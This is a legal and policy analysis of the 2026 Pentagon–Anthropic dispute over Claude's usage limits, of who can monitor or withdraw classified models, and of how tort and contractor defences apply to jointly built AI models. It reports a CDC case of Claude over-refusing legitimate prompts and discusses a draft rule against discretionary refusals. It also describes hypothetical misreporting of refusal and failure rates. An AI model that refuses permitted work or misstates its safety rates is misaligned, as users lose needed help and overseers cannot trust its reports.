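The demand led to a public break with Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behaviour, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, keeps some of the training. Its monitoring software can only record risk scores, and its looser usage policy allows, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the policy always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

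In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

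The Pentagon's objection was partly practical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander has good reason not to want to make such a call in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

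On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Military users got up to six months to switch. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. It is part of the Department of Energy, which had signed a Genesis Mission memorandum with Anthropic in December.

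The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress wrote the supply chain laws to guard against sabotage, such as a hostile power hiding a back door in military equipment. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. In California, Anthropic challenged the designation made under a 2010 defence purchasing law, along with the President's and Hegseth's directives. In Washington, it challenged the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

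On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no authority to ban contractors from all business with it. The evidence for a sabotage risk was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no means to do this, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so the ruling does not give companies a right to have their safeguards accepted.

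The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On free speech, the majority found that the company was designated for refusing contract terms, not for what it had said, as summarised in Reason's headline, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

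The Washington ruling affects other developers. If a company's insistence on limits can support a finding that it might tamper with its product, then insisting on limits is risky even for a company that has never tampered with one. A developer with doubts about a military use may therefore keep them to itself.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The California ruling against the wider ban still stands.

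The government's lawyers have described limits to the California designation. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they said a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a saboteur could do a lot of harm through the code.

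### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and has published an account that quotes some of the contract. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI names three uses it rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. In early March the two sides added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

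OpenAI says it protects these limits partly by running the models in the cloud, deciding what safety software runs with them, and keeping its own security-cleared staff involved. Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but he had negotiated with the same officials.

Under their contracts, Anthropic had a prohibition but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI accepted a broad permission and kept some control over the running system. OpenAI's approach could be stronger in practice, because software can block a request before any harm occurs, whereas a breach of contract comes to light only if someone reports it. If OpenAI's software blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon could cite its permission to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over its safety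 software. An outsider would need to read the whole contract to know which term prevails.

### Who can test, monitor or withdraw a classified model

The Anthropic case produced unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can do once its model is on a military system. According to the California court, the answer for Claude Gov is very little:

- **Testing:** The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, and only responds to feedback and requests.
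- **Monitoring:** Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that the monitoring software records. The scores are useful only if somebody in government reads them.
- **Withdrawal:** Anthropic can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. To fix a fault, it must train a replacement, which the Pentagon then has to test and install.

The Pentagon holds nearly all the practical power to prevent harm. The developer knows the most about how the model was trained, but it would learn of a failure only if the Pentagon told it. A company could reasonably refuse to guarantee a system under these conditions. An injured outsider would have even less information, and the state secrets privilege might keep the logs out of court.

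Even the Pentagon can be slow to withdraw a model. In March its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 per cent of the classified AI work had left Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to follow within weeks. This was a planned move to new suppliers, partly affected by a court injunction, and officials could presumably switch off a dangerous model faster, but staff who relied on it would then have to work without it.

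#### Training on classified data

In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. By September, Vincent was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Tuning can mean anything from giving a model new instructions to retraining it on secret intelligence reports, so these deployments don't necessarily mean that classified training has begun.

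Such training would make a purchased model a jointly developed one, as retraining at a national laboratory does, and secrecy would make its faults even harder to trace. A model can repeat fragments of its training data, so the new weights would probably have to stay on classified systems. The company then couldn't copy them to its own laboratory to investigate a strange answer. Only staff with the right clearance could look at the data. National Law Review notes that when a model learns from sensitive but unclassified records, its summaries and analyses may need the same protection as those records, and that there is no policy guidance on this.

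A contract could deal with some of this in advance by requiring cleared company staff to take part in testing, naming an official who can suspend the model, and obliging the Pentagon to give the company a redacted description of any serious fault. Without terms like these, the company's knowledge of its model goes out of date the first time the model is retrained. The EU's AI Act excludes defence, so it would not fill the gap for a European military model either.

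### The argument over who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Armed forces with several suppliers would also face several sets of private rules, which might change with a new owner or policy team. Refusals by a model can also do harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude was refusing some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases look alike whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with the agency and third parties to fix the problem, but in a military emergency there might be no time to do this.

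The developer's best argument for setting safeguards is its knowledge of the model. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and he accepted that the military makes military decisions. Similarly, a crane manufacturer can state a maximum load without usurping the builder's authority. But if officials can override a developer's limit without telling the developer, the limit works only if they choose to follow it.

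This argument supports Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons better than its restriction on mass surveillance. Whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer reliably enough to fire a weapon is an engineering question. The developer has relevant test results, and better models could eventually change the answer. Whether the government should assemble profiles of millions of Americans from data it can lawfully obtain is mainly a political question. Anthropic did raise a technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective, so the central objection would remain. Congress could address that objection by passing a law. Until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to such surveillance, which makes the refusal valuable but is also a reason to be uneasy about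 depending on it.

A company can always decline to sell, but whether it can sell and keep a veto is a harder question. For limits based on reliability, a workable compromise is for the developer to write down what the model can't safely do and for the agency to overrule those limits only through a named official who records the reasons. If the agency does overrule them, the developer is not responsible for the result. The agency would still make the final decision, and an investigator could later find out who made it.

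### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The same dispute reached civilian purchasing in March 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, published a draft AI clause about a week after it removed Claude from its own AI platform. The draft would give agencies a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and prohibit the system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Other terms would bar suppliers from training their models on government data and require American AI systems.

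White House purchasing rules from April 2025 already required agencies to stop suppliers from using non-public government data to train models for purposes outside the contract. The term on refusals goes much further. Developers train refusals into a model for all its customers at once, and a model can't easily distinguish a discretionary policy from a safety measure. If it refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, an agency with a lawful reason to ask might call that a breach. The supplier might then have to build a version with fewer safeguards for government and test it separately.

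GSA extended the comment period to 3 April. A draft clause does not bind a supplier until an agency puts it into a contract, and suppliers can try to negotiate before then. The clearest improvement would be a definition that distinguishes refusals based on a documented hazard from those based on a supplier's views.

### What the False Claims Act can punish

Whatever a contract says about control, the False Claims Act makes a contractor liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money or makes a false statement to support one. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private whistleblower, often an employee, can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

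According to National Law Review, the statements most likely to cause trouble in AI contracts include those that overstate a model's accuracy, falsely imply that the company tested it in certain conditions, hide known limitations or misdescribe the training data. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons, but the rate in its own logs is 80 per cent. If the agency paid $10 million and can show that the model was worthless to it, the company could owe $30 million before penalties.

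Under the False Claims Act, the claimant must prove that the statement was false, that the company knew, and that it mattered to the decision to pay. Fina and Suzor expect difficulties with all three in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*. A company might say that nobody understands how its model works well enough to have known about a flaw. But knowledge under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company that certifies a model as safe without testing it can't use the model's opacity as a defence.

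Fina and Suzor also warn that a model may have changed by the time a case begins. This is less of a problem than they suggest for some systems. The California court found that a deployed Claude model can't change on its own, so a saved copy would behave as it did when the agency paid. Someone has to keep that copy, and for a classified model it would have to be the government.

The hardest element to prove may be that the false statement mattered. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, an agency's decision to pay despite knowing about a problem is strong evidence that the problem was not material. Agencies that buy new AI models expect some errors, so a company can argue that the agency had accepted the flaw.

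The Act also doesn't penalise a company for skipping a safety test that the contract never required and the company never claimed to have run. Any money recovered goes to the treasury and the whistleblower, not to people the model injured. The Act is mainly useful because it gives companies a reason to be candid. A company that tells the agency in writing what its model can't do has little risk of liability under the Act over those limits, and warning the government of known dangers is also one condition of the government contractor defence.

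## When an injured person can sue the company

A person whom a jointly developed model injures usually has no contract with the organisations that built it. A lawsuit therefore rests on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which in the United States is mostly state law. Lawyers tend to plead several claims together:

- negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test that a careful developer would have run
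- defective design, meaning that the product was more dangerous than it should have been
- failure to warn, meaning that the company didn't tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of

An injured person can sue a company for negligence if it was careless, or bring a strict liability claim for defective design, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of several lawsuits over conversations with ChatGPT, argue that the chatbot did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts in many states instead ask whether the company could have adopted a safer design at a reasonable cost. For either claim, the injured person must also show that the carelessness or defect caused the injury. Courts usually reject claims for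 purely financial loss.

### Whether an AI model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and software companies have long argued that they provide a service. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida rejected that argument for a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that software is not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The court treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, but not for claims about ideas or expression (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*). This early ruling let most of the case continue but did not decide whether the app was defective.

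AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In another case, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). The largest test may come in California, where a February 2026 order coordinated a group of lawsuits against OpenAI (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review reports that there are twelve lawsuits in the group and that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing.

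The Florida court's distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to a scientific model. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product, after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A model that gives a chemist the wrong boiling point resembles the encyclopedia, but a court would be more likely to call a model a product if it opened the wrong valve through a laboratory's control software, as a faulty machine might. Some failures of Genesis-Science-1 could be of this second kind.

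Strict liability also normally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. A company that publishes open weights for free can argue that it sold nothing, although a claimant could compare the release to a free sample if the company hoped to attract paying customers. The company can also argue that someone substantially changed the model after its release. If the strict liability claim fails for any of these reasons, the claimant can still sue for negligence.

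### The government contractor defence

A company that worked for the government may also have the government contractor defence, which can protect it from state-law injury claims over something the government directed it to do. The modern form of this defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. He argued that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

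Boyle's father had also blamed a faulty repair to the flight control system. The appeals court rejected that claim because he had not shown that Sikorsky's repair work, rather than the Navy's, caused the malfunction. People injured by a joint AI model could easily have the same problem, since a laboratory and a company may both have worked on the part that failed.

In the hatch case, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law can displace state injury law, even though Congress had passed no statute on the matter. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment often means weighing safety against combat effectiveness. The discretionary function exception protects the government from lawsuits over such policy choices. If juries could penalise the manufacturer for the same choices, Scalia argued, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices,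 and the government would pay anyway.

The Court therefore ruled that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment when:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not

Approval and conformity together show that a government officer, and not merely the contractor, considered the feature. Without the duty to warn, a company would have an incentive to hide risks, because revealing one might lose it the contract and hiding one would not make it liable to an injured person.

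Scalia gave two examples of when the defence does not apply. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way their hatches open, so the defence does not protect the manufacturer. It generally does not protect the manufacturer either if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its construction. A state can require a safety feature in that air conditioner because the manufacturer can include it and still deliver what the government ordered.

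The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected a stricter version of the defence. That version would have protected a contractor only if it had little part in the design, or had told the government about the risks and about safer alternatives it could reasonably have known of. Scalia thought that rule would discourage contractors from taking an active part in design. An AI company can therefore do most of the technical work and still use the defence. But it has to persuade a jury that it met the conditions, unless the evidence is so clear that no reasonable jury could disagree.

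### Yearsley and the right to avoid a trial

*Boyle* concerned equipment that the government bought. An older rule protects contractors that do work on the government's instructions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor had built dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation. The dikes diverted the current, the contractor's paddle steamers sped up the erosion, and the river washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out the government's will, as long as the project was within Congress's constitutional power.

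This rule imposes no separate duty to warn, but the contractor must have had valid authority for the harmful act and stayed within it. The Court also noted that the Yearsleys could seek compensation from the government if it had taken their property. Most people injured by an AI accident would have no comparable constitutional claim, so protecting the contractor could leave them worse off than the Yearsleys.

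Some contractors argued that *Yearsley* gave them a share of the government's immunity, including a right to avoid trial. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO Group runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, under a federal contract. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued on behalf of people held there. He alleged that GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay and threatened those who refused with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. He also alleged that GEO paid detainees $1 a day for other work. GEO answered that the government had authorised these policies. The trial judge found that the contract did not instruct GEO to adopt them, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

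Justice Elena Kagan explained why the company couldn't appeal before trial. An immunity can protect people even if they broke the law, but *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully and within its instructions. It is therefore a defence on the merits, meaning a reason why the contractor did nothing wrong, and an appeals court can review it after the trial. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result, but asked instead whether an early appeal was needed to protect an important public interest, and found none strong enough.

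For an AI company, the ruling mainly affects how long it spends in litigation and which documents it must hand over. Menocal sued in 2014, and the case still had not gone to trial when the Supreme Court ruled. A company that cannot appeal early may have to produce training records, test results and internal messages, and let the other side question its engineers under oath. These records may be the only way for an injured person to find out what went wrong. The company also has more reason to settle, even if it expects its defence to succeed eventually.

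### Hencely and departures from instructions

Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far contractors can rely on either defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Fluor was a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army required its contractors to hire Afghans where possible. The Army screened Ahmad Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A Fluor subcontractor then hired him.

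Nayeb built a bomb on the base, using tools he did not need for his job. On Veterans Day 2016, he walked unescorted for nearly an hour after his shift, although Fluor was supposed to keep him in constant view. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Nayeb before Nayeb could reach a crowd at a race. Nayeb detonated the bomb, killing five people and wounding 17, including Hencely. The blast fractured Hencely's skull. The Army investigated and held Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised Nayeb poorly.

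Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case under a rule that barred nearly all such claims against contractors working under military command in wartime, even when the contractor had disobeyed the military. The Supreme Court rejected the rule by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that neither the Constitution nor any statute displaced Hencely's claim, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and state law.

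Thomas added that Fluor had no reason to be surprised, because the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 that *Boyle* did not protect them outside procurement and that they should expect to answer for their own employees' negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the decision also displaced similar rules that appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia had used.

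Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government, so state injury law does not apply on a base in a war zone. A trial would inevitably examine military decisions, and Fluor planned to blame the Army for admitting Nayeb. Commanders might have to testify, and sensitive documents might come out. Contractors might also start weighing commanders' orders against what a jury could say years later. And because the Army is immune, Fluor might have to pay for all of Hencely's losses even if the Army shared the blame.

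The dissent's description of the trial is convincing, and a similar trial could follow if a jointly built AI model failed. The company would blame the laboratory's data or tests, and the laboratory might not be in court to respond. But Alito's legal argument depends on the federal government's power over war, so it would not protect a company that helped build a model for chemistry or materials research.

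It is unclear how far *Hencely* changed the *Boyle* test. Thomas described *Boyle* as covering cases where the government has directed a contractor "to do the very thing" that the lawsuit is about. Scalia's 1988 opinion in *Boyle* required only that the government approve the design, which he expected the contractor would sometimes have created. Thomas repeated the three conditions, so approval probably still suffices. But he wrote of "precise specifications" where Scalia had written "reasonably precise specifications", though this may be only shorthand. Still, an injured person can now argue that the government does not direct a company to do something just by approving the company's own plan.

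### Precise specifications

None of these cases involved a trained model, so a court would have to reason by analogy. An official can see an escape hatch in a drawing but can't tell how a model will behave from its billions of parameters, and the model's developers discover much of that behaviour only through testing.

The clearest way to specify a behaviour is to write it into the contract. A requirement that a model answer cleared users' questions about culturing dangerous bacteria is about as precise as a drawing of a hatch. A requirement to score at least 90 per cent on a chemistry test is more like the cooling capacity of the air conditioner, because the company chooses how to reach the score and could add a safeguard without breaching the contract. Most performance targets for AI models are of this second kind.

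A commercial model that an agency buys in its standard form resembles the helicopter ordered by model number, and the company would generally have no defence for the model's behaviour. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term doesn't change this, because it determines what the military may do with the model but doesn't specify how the model will respond. A written order to remove a particular safeguard would be much closer to a specification.

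#### Approving a dataset

A joint project raises the harder question of whether an agency that approved the training data also approved what the model learned from it. The company could argue that it did, because the data, the training code and the settings together fully determine the model. An official who approves a drawing of a hatch approves the hatch, even if the official overlooks a flaw in the design. On the company's argument, an official who approves the data, code and settings should likewise be treated as having approved the resulting model.

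The injured person could reply that a dataset does not show how the model will behave in the way that a drawing shows the hatch. Scalia required precise specifications to ensure that an officer had considered the feature in question. An official who approved ten million chemistry records may have considered what they contained, but probably never considered whether the model would learn to leave out a safety step. This seems the better argument in most cases, but it is weaker where the connection between the data and the behaviour is obvious. If an agency insisted on including a collection of nerve agent recipes over the company's objections, it could hardly deny choosing a model that could give information about nerve agents.

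#### Approving an evaluation plan

Approval of an evaluation plan is even weaker evidence, because the plan describes the tests and not the results. Suppose the plan contains no test for whether the model gives unsafe instructions about compressed gas. By approving the plan, the agency agreed that the contract doesn't require that test, but the company may still run it. An injured person's claim that a careful developer would have run the test therefore doesn't conflict with the plan. The company would have a better defense if the agency had prohibited extra tests or set a deadline that left no time for them.

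Approval of the test results is different, because if officials read examples of the harmful behaviour, discussed them with the company and accepted the model, they considered the behaviour itself. But in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about five Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that a signature without a real review does not count as approval.

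The official who gave the approval must also have had the power to give it. In a cooperative project, the person who accepts the tests may be a laboratory scientist who works for the operator. Unless the Department of Energy has given the operator authority to decide, an injured person can argue that the United States never approved anything. A company that wants to rely on the defence should therefore get a named federal official's signature.

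### Conformity

The delivered model must also match what the government approved. In manufacturing, this condition separates a flaw in the design from a flaw in one item, such as a hatch with a cracked hinge. Digital copies of a model are identical, so a mismatch usually arises between versions instead. Training involves random choices, so repeating a run with the same data can produce a model that behaves differently. Approving one version therefore doesn't automatically cover the next. If the laboratory retrains the model after delivery, both sides will need a saved copy of the original to show whether the fault was already there.

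Many AI requirements are statistical, which makes it harder to judge whether a model conforms to them. Suppose a contract requires the model to refuse at least 99 per cent of a set of 1,000 dangerous requests. The model refuses 995, so it passes, but in use it answers a similar request and someone is injured. The company would argue that the agency accepted up to ten failures in a thousand, while the injured person would argue that the agency set a minimum and did not require any failures. A safer model would also have satisfied the contract, so the air conditioner example seems to apply.

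The company is in a stronger position if the agency chose the failure rate as a trade-off. For example, officials might accept a 1 per cent failure rate because a stricter model refused too many legitimate questions about disease, a problem the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with commercial Claude. They would then be weighing safety against usefulness, which is the kind of judgement *Boyle* protects.

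Broad safety clauses can work against the company. If a contract says the model must not give dangerous instructions, a dangerous instruction is evidence that the model did not meet the contract. After *Hencely*, a company that departs from what the government told it to do can't avoid a claim over that departure by saying it was working for the government. This also applies to promises about process. If the contract requires staff to check laboratory data for hazardous files and the company skips the check, it can't use its government work as a defence to a claim that skipping the check caused the injury.

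### What the company must disclose

Under *Boyle*, a supplier must tell the government about dangers the supplier knows of but the government doesn't. AI companies often know how frequently a model fails without knowing why. Suppose tests show that a model that controls laboratory equipment skips a pressure check in one out of 500 runs, and the engineers can't find the cause. At ten runs a day, the laboratory should expect a skipped check about once every 50 days.

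The company should report the known rate of skipped safety checks even though nobody knows the cause, because that rate is a danger and Scalia's wording refers to dangers, not their causes. A useful warning would have to give the rate, the number of runs behind it, the test conditions and the possible injuries. It should also state that the cause is unknown, since the failure might therefore be much more common in untested conditions. A report that the model completes 99.8 per cent of runs correctly would be accurate, but it would hide that the remaining runs all have the same dangerous fault.

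The condition covers only what the company actually knows. This is a weakness, because a company that runs fewer tests will know of fewer dangers. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can also consider what the company should have known, but a successful government contractor defence ends that claim. An agency can reduce the problem by requiring specific tests in the contract. A company that then skips them has not followed the government's instructions for developing the model.

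The company does not have to warn the government about dangers the government already knows about, and in a joint project, laboratory staff may have found the fault first. But at most national laboratories, the staff work for the operator, not the United States, so warning them may not be enough. A court might treat the operator as the government's representative, but it would be safer for the company to also warn the federal official in charge of the contract.

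#### Warnings to users

A warning to the government doesn't necessarily settle a claim that the company failed to warn users. In *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995), a federal appeals court treated the two separately. The defence covers a failure to warn only if the government used its own judgement in approving the warnings and the contractor supplied those warnings. A company could therefore defeat a claim about a model's design but lose one about its documentation. If an agency reviews a model's behaviour closely but leaves the user guide to the company, the company can add a warning without breaching its contract.

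The company might instead argue that it reasonably relied on an expert buyer to warn the buyer's staff. Many states accept some form of this argument. It is fairly strong when the buyer is a national laboratory, but much weaker for an open-weight model that students and small firms can download.

These warnings concern faults in the model. In one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI denies that it had a different duty, which is to warn of what a user might do. It argues it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A laboratory accident would usually involve the more familiar duty to tell users about known weaknesses.

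### Civilian projects and cooperative research

Scalia wrote the three conditions for military equipment, and appeals courts disagree about whether they also cover civilian products. In *Nielsen v. George Diamond Vogel Paint Co.* (1990), the Ninth Circuit limited the defence to military equipment and refused it to a paint manufacturer whose product injured a civilian worker for the Army Corps of Engineers. In *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993), the Third Circuit allowed the defence for a company that built an ambulance to federal specifications. The Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington State, home to Berkeley Lab and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, so a company sued there over a civilian model would find it harder to use the defence.

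The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, but some justices have addressed it. Justice William Brennan complained in his 1988 dissent that the defence would reach any made-to-order device, from a space shuttle to a mail van. Alito wrote in his *Hencely* dissent that the *Boyle* analysis would have been the same if a civilian agency had bought the helicopter. Neither statement binds lower courts. Scalia's argument about prices applies to civilian purchases, but his argument about combat effectiveness does not.

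Cooperative research is further from the original case because the government buys nothing. Scalia worried that contractors would refuse to make the government's design or would charge more for it. A cooperative research agreement has no contract price to raise, and the chance that a company would refuse to take part is, on its own, a weak reason to displace state law. A company that followed a detailed order in the project's statement of work might instead use the *Yearsley* defence, which doesn't require a purchase. But the U.S. Supreme Court described that defence in *Hencely* as covering a contractor sued "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested", and in a joint project the company chooses much of its own work.

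The Department of Energy's other transaction agreements fall somewhere in between because they involve payment, but the government may be supporting research rather than ordering a particular product. The more exactly the agreement describes what the company must build, the stronger the company's defense.

By these standards, Arcee would have a weak defence for most of Genesis-Science-1's behaviour, because the model is for civilian science, Arcee controls the final mix of training data, and it plans to release the weights itself. Its defence would be stronger if an injury came from a task or behaviour that the Department had ordered in detail.

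### Two accidents at a military laboratory

Suppose the Army buys a model to run experiments at one of its chemistry laboratories. Earlier systems stopped whenever a reading looked unusual and waited for a person, which ruined samples, so the Army's contract requires the model to continue a reaction without waiting for confirmation. The company objects in writing. In its tests, the model missed a dangerous rise in pressure in one of 2,000 runs, and a person would have caught it. An Army official reads the test report, decides that the research is worth the risk and approves the design. Months later, a vessel bursts and injures a visiting student.

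The company would probably win. The Army specified the behaviour, the model did what the contract required, and the company disclosed the danger. The student could try to sue the Army, but the decision looks like a policy choice, so the government may be immune. The better the official documented the decision, the less likely the student is to recover anything from either side. But the company would lose the defence if it had recorded a failure rate of one in 200 and reported one in 2,000.

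Suppose nobody asked for the behaviour. The Army supplies twenty years of laboratory logs as training data. Technicians always vented the vessel before opening it but rarely wrote this down, so the model learns the procedure without the venting step. The Army approved the logs and an evaluation plan that didn't test this step. A student follows the model's instructions and is burned.

In this second case the company would probably lose the defence, because it could have taught the model to include venting and still satisfied every term of the contract. The student would then have to prove an ordinary claim, for example that a careful developer would have had a chemist review the procedures before delivery. The company would blame the Army's incomplete logs and could win on that ground, but a jury would at least consider what the company did. This student therefore has a better chance of compensation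 than the student whom the Army knowingly put at risk, who may have none.

### The case for and against the defence

Supporters of the defence think it is unfair to penalise a company for obeying. If the government makes an informed choice to accept a danger, voters and Congress can hold officials to account, and a jury that blames the supplier is in effect reviewing the government's decision. Liability could also raise prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that, within days of *Hencely*, contractors were preparing to reconsider their risks and prices. A small AI company might avoid government work if one accident could bankrupt it.

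The defence could also improve safety, because a company that wants to use it has to get clear instructions and disclose what it knows, and both leave a record. Under *Boyle*, an AI developer that doubts a military use of its model has good reason to put its doubts in writing, even if the Pentagon might then see it as an unreliable supplier.

Brennan's dissent contains the main objections. Contractors had asked Congress for years to limit their liability, and Congress had not agreed, so he thought unelected judges should not create the defence themselves. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) accepts that the ruling fits poorly with Scalia's usual views, but argues that the Constitution supports it because the executive branch buys military equipment under powers granted by the Constitution and Congress. That argument answers Brennan's objection about judges' authority better than his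 objection about injured people. He warned that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice a defect, and that the manufacturer would escape liability even if any competent engineer would have found it.

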